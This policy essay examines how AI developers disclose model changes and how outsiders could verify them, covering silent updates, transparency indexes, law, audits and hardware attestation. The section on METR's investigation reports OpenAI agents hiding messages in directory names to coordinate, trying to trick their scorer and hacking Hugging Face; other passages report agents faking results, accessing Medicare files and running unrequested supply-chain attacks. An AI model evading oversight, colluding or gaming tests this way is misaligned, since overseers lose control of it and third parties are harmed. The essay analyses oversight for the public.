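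The reports that Anthropic lowered the default effort level are therefore correct, but Anthropic announced the change. It wrote in the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, that Opus 4.6 "now defaults to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers", and it explained its reasons in a message inside the program. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, confirmed the change again in mid-April (Fortune, 2026). The notes omitted Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic later said was also affected. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic added startup notices and a control for choosing the effort level.

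A true silent update followed on 16 April. Anthropic had just released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, so it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *Changelog* has dozens of entries for that day, including one about a colour theme, but none mentions this instruction.

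Weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April and told users about it three days later.

The other change, made on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the problem, partly because two unrelated internal experiments interfered, and the company fixed it on 10 April.

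The three changes affected different users at different times, so customers had little chance of working out what was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. She could show a decline from these files, but not which of Anthropic's changes had caused it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers the previous summer, when the company also found it hard to tell early complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

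Anthropic lost some trust because of the delay. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. One user quoted by InfoQ objected that changing a system prompt after publishing benchmark results for an older one "feels deceptive". Anthropic could have disclosed the prompt change even though it had not noticed the loss of quality. Users whose results got worse after 16 April would then have known of a possible cause.

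### Which changes should count

Current AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining how large a change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty, including one for capability and one for drift. The capability trigger would apply when a change moves benchmark results past a threshold, significantly alters what the system refuses, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The developer would then have to fully re-evaluate the system. The drift trigger would apply when the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift measurably, and would require the developer to update its documentation.

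A component trigger would require the developer to log any change to a part of the served system, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the computing budget for each answer. The developer would have to do this within a set period, even if it had seen no effect on behaviour.

The Claude Code episode is a useful test of this proposal. The instruction of 16 April would probably not have set off the capability trigger, because Anthropic's tests before release found no loss, and a drop of 3% on one test might have fallen below the threshold anyway. The component trigger would have covered the instruction. The bug would have been harder to catch, because Anthropic thought it was releasing a harmless efficiency measure and might have logged it as one under a component trigger. A drift trigger would have caught the bug only if the fixed prompts included long sessions resumed after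 an hour's break.

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and do not settle how to calibrate them. If the thresholds are low, important entries could get lost in a long log. For example, readers might have missed a line about the system prompt among the dozens of entries for 16 April. A developer could also tune its system to give steady answers to the fixed prompts while its behaviour changed on other prompts. Changing the fixed prompts regularly, or keeping some secret, would make this harder. The scheme suits hosted models best, since a developer that has released open weights cannot log what other companies do to them.

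### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader measure suggests that disclosure has worsened since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, which range from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

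Part of the fall comes from changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team revised the indicators, made several stricter and scored four companies for the first time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven received lower scores in 2025, with Meta falling 29 points and Mistral 37.

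Companies disclose least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on, so a buyer cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it saw the questions in training. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the indicators for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

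IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses. These companies may disclose more because their customers demand it, though a comparison of thirteen companies cannot rule out other explanations. A company that is open about how it built a model may still document changes to it poorly. AI21 Labs, for example, scored 66 in the index but only 34.3% on the Silent Updates scorecard.

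### What the law requires, and for whom

Buyers who cannot get information by bargaining may be able to get it by law, depending on their place in the supply chain. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build those models into their own products enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do.

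Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information that developers must give integrators. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters (its weights), input and output formats and licence, along with the technical requirements for integration and the type and origin of the training data. It does not include safety test results, filters or system prompts. An integrator could receive everything on the list and still not know which snapshot of the model the developer had tested.

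The hospital has no right to this information under Article 53(1)(b), because it only uses the finished product. The public has no such right either, although another part of the article requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give the information to integrators unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

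The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, combines the required information in one documentation form. The form shows whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or integrators. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request. Developers that sign the Code agree to keep the form up to date, keep old versions for ten years and normally answer an integrator's request for further information within 14 days. The Code encourages them to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

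American state laws make more of the information public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a general safety framework. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

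New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. They will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Neither state's law requires an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a finished product.

Probably none of these rules would have required Anthropic to publish its April instruction. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European Commission's guidance on substantial modifications uses a threshold based on computing power, which applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training.

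A legal duty to publish does not ensure that companies will do so. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. Of the five summaries it found from other developers, all but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, met the standard. Small teams had written some of those four, so the large companies can hardly claim that the task is too difficult. However, the European Commission could not fine developers for violations until August 2026, so these findings describe how companies behaved before they faced a penalty.

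### Claims that nobody can check

Critics of disclosure object that a buyer who cannot check a developer's statement has only the developer's word for it. A change log may list every update or leave out the embarrassing ones, and a hospital reading it cannot tell which. Even an announced fix can be hard for customers to confirm. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic announced it had removed instructions to be brief from Claude Code's system prompt, a Reddit user found them still there.

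The usual reply is that developers can be punished for false public statements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misstating whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in response to a formal request. Claims about ordinary matters, such as the quality of a coding tool, fall under general laws on contracts and deceptive trade practices.

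How well fines deter false statements depends on their size and the chance of getting caught. If a false claim is worth 5 million to a developer, a fine of 1 million would not deter it even if discovery were certain. A fine of 15 million would deter it only if the chance of discovery were greater than one in three. The developer also risks losing customers, which may worry it more than the fine. However, the developer holds most of the records that would expose a false claim about a served model, so discovery often depends on an employee who speaks out, a court that orders disclosure or an official investigation.

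Liability also requires a statement precise enough to be false. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5 without naming the snapshot it tested, so poor results from one snapshot would not prove the published figures wrong. If OpenAI had named the snapshot and the test date, a single internal record could contradict the published results. This is a good reason to require fixed version names and dated logs even while outsiders cannot verify them, because a whistleblower or a court could compare them with the company's records from the time.

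The threat of punishment does not prevent honest mistakes. SB 53 exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have told its customers that weeks of testing had found no loss of quality from the new instruction. Customers would have concluded that quality had not dropped, and they would have been wrong.

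## The case for auditors with privileged access

Anthropic tested its April instruction honestly but too narrowly, and no change log would have shown that. An outside expert who had read the test plan might have asked for broader tests before the release. Supporters of privileged access want independent specialists to make such checks routinely. These auditors would review confidential material without disclosing it and publish conclusions that buyers and regulators could use.

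This view accepts much of the argument for secrecy. The hospital with the writing assistant needs someone competent to test the classifier and report whether it works, but it has no use for the exact threshold. Companies already have similar arrangements with financial auditors, who examine their accounts, and penetration testers, who try to break into their networks.

### What an auditor gains from access

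*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors privileged access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each input), and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

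Auditors often look for attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. An auditor with black-box access has to try inputs and see which ones work. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, make that change, and repeat. This works best on images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, while text can only change by a whole word or word fragment. Even so, Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running the calculation on an open model and then trying the result on the closed ones.

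Developers try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but fine-tuning on a few new examples can bring them back. An auditor who fine-tunes the model can find out whether an ability is gone or only dormant.

An auditor can also look for evidence inside the model. Suppose a chatbot is suspected of pandering to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query it can report that no pandering appeared in the conversations collected. Showing that the model's internal numbers contain no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that the model will treat both alike. Methods for reading those numbers are still imperfect, so an auditor could miss information that is there.

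Documents can point to problems that no query would suggest. If they show that the people whose judgements trained a model came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which biases to test for. Internal test reports show what the developer knew and how it responded, so they are evidence of the developer's conduct as well as the model's behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that queries show how the system behaves in practice, with less risk than deeper access. It does not settle when an auditor needs more. For invented dosages, the hospital's best evidence is probably a black-box test of the assistant it has bought. But if the assistant refuses a dangerous request, that test cannot show whether the model or a filter stopped it, which matters to anyone who might remove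 the filter. Researchers have since measured the value of access more directly, by planting hidden objectives in models and asking audit teams to find them.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a detailed scheme. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already test models for developers, so some of them have a professional stake in the demand for audits.

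Their main concern is the "abstraction error", a finding that is correct about the thing examined but misleading about the company. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled while selected partners use a preview version with weaker safeguards. The auditor might also test a different configuration from the one customers use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harmful work when a program chains many small tasks together. A company can also protect its public API well but store its weights carelessly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the API's filters.

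Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far to rely on a given audit. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
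| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals, internal documents, interviews across the company | Sloppy safety practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, safety-related messages and computing records | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware |
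| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, physical tests of chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It would typically conclude that three weeks of testing through an API turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's tests to check the results.

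The most useful addition for a buyer at level 2 may be a check that the audited model is the one customers receive. The developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied don't offer customers this check, but an auditor could do it on customers' behalf without publishing anything about the weights.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer whose systems are within a year of the state of the art, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. The cost would be small for a large company. For a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a small start-up might drop a product rather than pay for an audit.

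The scheme mainly covers developers with closed weights. It does not directly address companies that build products on other companies' models, so even a flawless audit of the developer would not cover the hospital's integrator.

### Why nobody can yet do the upper two levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. With great uncertainty, they thought the methods for level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for level 4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

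An auditor at these levels has to establish that the company has not left out anything important. This is hard because small acts can have large effects. For example, an employee can disable a safety feature with a simple change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

One partial answer is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records account for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's chips can perform 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the records account for 97% of that, the remainder is 3 × 10²⁵, too little to train a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶. If they account for only 85%, the remainder is 1.5 × 10²⁶, enough to train a frontier model in secret. The method limits how large a secret training run could be, but stripping the safeguards from an existing model takes so little computing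 power that it could go unnoticed in either case. The paper therefore also proposes rewards for whistleblowers.

Secrecy is another obstacle, as it is in arms control negotiations, because the records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Auditors could divide the sensitive material among themselves, or use cryptography that proves a statement about data without revealing the data. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that lets evaluators run private tests on a model they cannot copy. So far, they have tested it only on small models that are not in commercial use.

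Finally, the auditor has to keep monitoring the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditors who work inside the company with at least an employee's access, as happens at large banks and American nuclear plants. They also suggest a data diode, a one-way link that could continuously report whether a data centre was still running the audited model, without letting anyone send commands back in. Attestation, in which chips sign a statement of what they are running, would serve a similar purpose.

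### When an audit expires

An audit can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer may change the system after the auditor leaves. A level 2 audit lasts for months, so if a model changed as often as the one behind deepseek-chat, the audit could easily describe a version that had already been replaced.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions on which its conclusion depends, such as the model version and the safety settings. If a condition changed, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change. Auditors would check slow-moving matters, such as the company's governance, once or twice a year, and do further reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the API and the system's configuration.

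As with Abraham and Bucknall's triggers, someone has to decide how large a change must be to suspend a certificate. No product would stay certified for long if every edit to a system prompt counted. But if only new weights counted, Claude Code would have stayed certified through all three of the changes that made it worse in March and April.

### Models that never leave the company

The argument for privileged access is strongest when a developer deploys a model only internally, because outsiders cannot query the model, ask customers about it or read reviews. They therefore could not test what the developer disclosed publicly.

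Internal versions can also be more dangerous than products built on the same weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request and use for research. Staff may let an internal system change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. These systems can then shape the next public model in ways nobody outside the company sees. Regulators know more about what happens in other risky industries. American inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

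The paper finds three gaps in how current and proposed laws deal with internal use, the first of which is their scope. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess the risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar non-compliant developers from releasing a model, but this would not penalize a company that never intended to release it. The EU AI Act probably covers many internal systems because it applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.

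The laws are also written as if a product changes little between assessments. California and New York require a summary of internal risks every quarter. A company could assess a system in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools in February. By March its abilities might be quite different, yet the company would not have to report early if it had classed each change as minor. The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to changes in a model's capability, but the developer again judges whether a change is material.

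Regulators still lack information, and they face the circular problem of needing facts about a developer to show that the law covers it. New York will require large developers to register, so the state will know whom to ask but not which internal systems they run. Both states receive summaries that they cannot independently check. In Europe, developers must give the regulator a detailed report when they put a model on the market, but for a purely internal model they mainly have to provide a high-level description of their safety procedures.

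An auditor inside the company could fill much of this gap, but probably not at the levels available now. A level 1 audit reveals little about internal systems, and a level 2 auditor can miss a system that the company hides. Only a level 3 auditor's remit covers everything the company does. The best argument for privileged access is therefore for level 3 audits, which nobody can yet carry out in full.

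### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI had been running the agents in ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. This was technically testing rather than internal deployment, but outsiders could see just as little of it.

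OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises both their report and OpenAI's own.

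OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, by writing them into directory names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the message board, and some of the agents that received them passed work on to others.

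Many of the agents believed their assigned problems were impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Hugging Face could look for traces of the intrusion on its own servers, but the evidence of motive was in the agents' messages and private reasoning, which OpenAI held.

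The investigation also shows how much a developer can control when it grants access voluntarily. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) explains that OpenAI defined the incident as the events of 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when agents first left notes for one another and got onto the internet. OpenAI's own report covers that earlier period, but in less depth.

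Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is an easy and useful way to assure readers that the published version is faithful to what the investigators learned, though it cannot cover material that OpenAI never showed them.

Reading the many records by hand was also "completely infeasible" in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice Sol lying to them, but wrote in their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Wijk told The Indian Express that the main fault of the AI analysis was that it was credulous and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

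Six days is shorter than even a level 1 audit, but the investigators read material that a level 1 auditor might never see. They could explain what the agents had done in the period they studied, but they could not rule out similar behaviour elsewhere in the company. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

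### A test with the filters off

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a version with the classifiers against cyberattacks switched off. The institute used this access to test how the model behaves without that safeguard. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

In a simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

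An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because the classifiers stay on in the public version. The result is most useful for judging what would happen if an attacker got round the classifiers or stole the weights. The hospital would need a separate test, with the classifiers running, to learn how often the released system would attempt such an attack.

### How Australia found out

Governments without privileged access depend on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that on 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event.

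For much of that time OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Another 10 to 40 days passed after it found out, depending on which day in August that was. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can shorten only the delay after discovery. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline both work this way, and they require a company to tell the state, not a foreign government. To shorten the delay before discovery, someone has to monitor the agents, and an outside monitor would have less reason than the developer to wait before reporting an incident.

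After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he could not be sure it was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

### Rules on audits and access

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has begun to send developers requests for information. If the Commission cannot tell from documents whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

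Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to independent external evaluation of their riskiest models, provided they can find qualified evaluators. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

American law gives outsiders less access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds no independent verification mechanism in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask.

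State legislators have also addressed audits in Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Brundage and colleagues do not assess that bill, but they warn against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. Developers would then have less reason to prevent harm, and the public would be falsely reassured.

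The White House instead obtained a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, so its value depends on whom the companies appoint and what they let the auditors see.

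Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who stay could watch internal systems as they change, which METR's team could not do in six days. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also restrict what they examine or end their access.

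### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Critics of auditing have good historical evidence. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the companies they judged.

An auditor whose fee is fixed in advance can still lose money by criticising the developer. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for this year's audit whatever the auditor concludes. If a favourable report brings a 90% chance of the same contract next year and a critical one brings 50%, criticism costs the auditor an expected $400,000. That is 40% of a year's revenue if the developer is its only client, and 4% if it has ten such clients.

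Other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. There may be too few frontier developers for each auditor to have that many, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also serve other kinds of companies.

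Ideally, according to the paper, developers would not pay auditors directly. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could distribute money from an industry levy. The paper recommends neither, because there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. In the meantime, it proposes standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop for the most lenient terms, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they examine.

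METR's investigators took no payment from OpenAI, following their own policy, although they used about $400,000 of its API credits. But even an unpaid auditor needs the developer's permission to return. After a harsh report, OpenAI might deny METR access to its next model, and that possibility could put pressure on METR even if OpenAI never mentioned it. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, but only if someone other than the developer picked the auditor.

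### Leaks, scarce experts and box-ticking

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run many white-box tests without holding a copy of the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and accept the auditor's programs through an interface. The auditor might first develop the programs on a mock model. The interface is hard to design because some harmless-looking outputs would let a clever user reconstruct the weights.

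Auditors who need fuller access could work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality agreements. There is a precedent for on-site inspection in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be a greater danger to its trade secrets than auditors are, since rivals regularly recruit them. That is a fair point about research methods, but a rival who hires an engineer gains less than a thief who copies the model's weights, so the weights deserve the strictest controls.

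There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They thought this workforce, with help from universities and larger firms, could probably cover the lower levels across the industry, but not the highest. They want an accreditation scheme, and teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Auditors may also refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so they propose limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. AI can take over some of the reading, though METR's experience with Sol suggests that people will have to check the AI's conclusions closely.

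Even if there were plenty of auditors, their audits could be of little use. Companies could tune their systems to an auditor's tests, as they could to Abraham and Bucknall's fixed prompts, and written standards may take years to change while models change in months. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can do more harm than none if it leads regulators to relax. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, keep some tests secret and follow up whatever looks suspicious. An oversight body modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

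Under the paper's proposal, auditors would record their methods in enough detail for a second team with the same access to redo the work, and the oversight body could order it to do so. This would give a sceptical buyer a reason to trust an auditor's word more than a developer's, even though both rest on evidence the buyer cannot see, because the second team could catch a false or careless report by checking the same files.

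## The case for technical proof

A second audit team can catch mistakes made by a careless first team, but the buyer still depends on people who have seen files the buyer has not. Supporters of technical proof want to reduce that dependence as much as possible. They argue that if hardware or mathematics can show which model computed an answer, a buyer such as a hospital does not have to take the word of the developer, the host or an auditor.

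The hashes in Replicate's version names fall short of this, because a customer cannot see whether the company's servers are running the files that a hash identifies. Three methods could make this possible to check. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it has loaded. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves mathematically that an answer came from particular weights. In recomputation, someone who has the weights runs the same request again and compares the results.

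### Attestation

The owner of a server can normally read and change everything on it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that keeps the owner out. The hardware encrypts the area's contents with keys the owner never holds. Intel and AMD build such areas into server processors. NVIDIA added them to its GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic, first in the Hopper generation (including the H100) and then in Blackwell (including the B200).

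Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, considered this hardware because tests on a model's answers often missed a substitute. They describe how a host could set up a protected service. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the core of the operating system and of the start-up program. The start-up program checks the disk, which holds the software that runs the model, and that software checks the hash of the weights. The chip signs a report with a secret key designed never to leave it, and the customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The software also creates an encryption key inside the protected area. A customer who encrypts a request with that key knows it will reach only the software in the report.

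The hospital, or its integrator, then compares the hash of the weights with the one in a published evaluation. If they match, the service is running the weights that the evaluator tested. Anyone can compute the hash of an open model from its files. The weights of a closed model can stay secret, but the software around them has to be open source, or outsiders would not know what the software's hash stood for. Customers of a closed model can at least check that the hash behind a model name stays the same. A company that relied on deepseek-chat would have seen the hash change whenever DeepSeek put new weights behind that name.

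Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model by serving Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on one H100. With a single request at a time, output fell 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens (words or word fragments) per second. With 64 requests at once, it fell less than 3%, from 971 to 943. They consider the second figure more important to hosts, which serve many customers at once and charge by the token. Users waited slightly longer for an answer to begin, 79 milliseconds instead of 68 under the heavier load.

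Newer hardware runs much larger models with a similar slowdown from protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on a machine with eight B200s. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% of its speed on four of the chips and about 3% on all eight. The largest model they ran had 397 billion weights. Protection slowed training more, by 10% to 13%.

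Protection does not slow the arithmetic. The delay comes from encrypting what passes between chips, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to the GPU. Standard software that sends instructions one by one can lose 30% to 40% of its speed, but bundling them removes most of that loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Even so, their results and those of Cai and colleagues make it hard for a host with recent NVIDIA chips to refuse because of lost speed.

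Many hosts, however, use other chips. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that protected GPUs are limited to certain NVIDIA models, and that a company running on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips would have to redesign its systems at great expense. A buyer also has to trust the manufacturer, because every signature depends on the manufacturer's key. Researchers have broken some protected hardware when they had physical access to it, and a host has that access to its own machines.

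Buyers can already rent protected GPUs. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered protected H100s for production use in September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports tests of two open models on a single protected H100 in the cloud, and cites Google's documentation for such machines.

These companies attest only the machine. The protection covers the processor's memory, the GPU's state and the traffic between the two, but not the H100's own memory or direct links between several H100s. Blackwell chips fix this weakness. Whoever rents the machine has to install a model, publish its hash and give customers a way to check it. A hospital's integrator could do this with an open model but not with GPT-5, because OpenAI does not release the weights.

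### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines it as a way for a prover to convince an auditor that it knows a secret that fits a public statement, without revealing the secret or making the auditor repeat the computation. Here the secret is the model's weights. The host commits to them by publishing a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular question. The buyer checks the proof against the published value.

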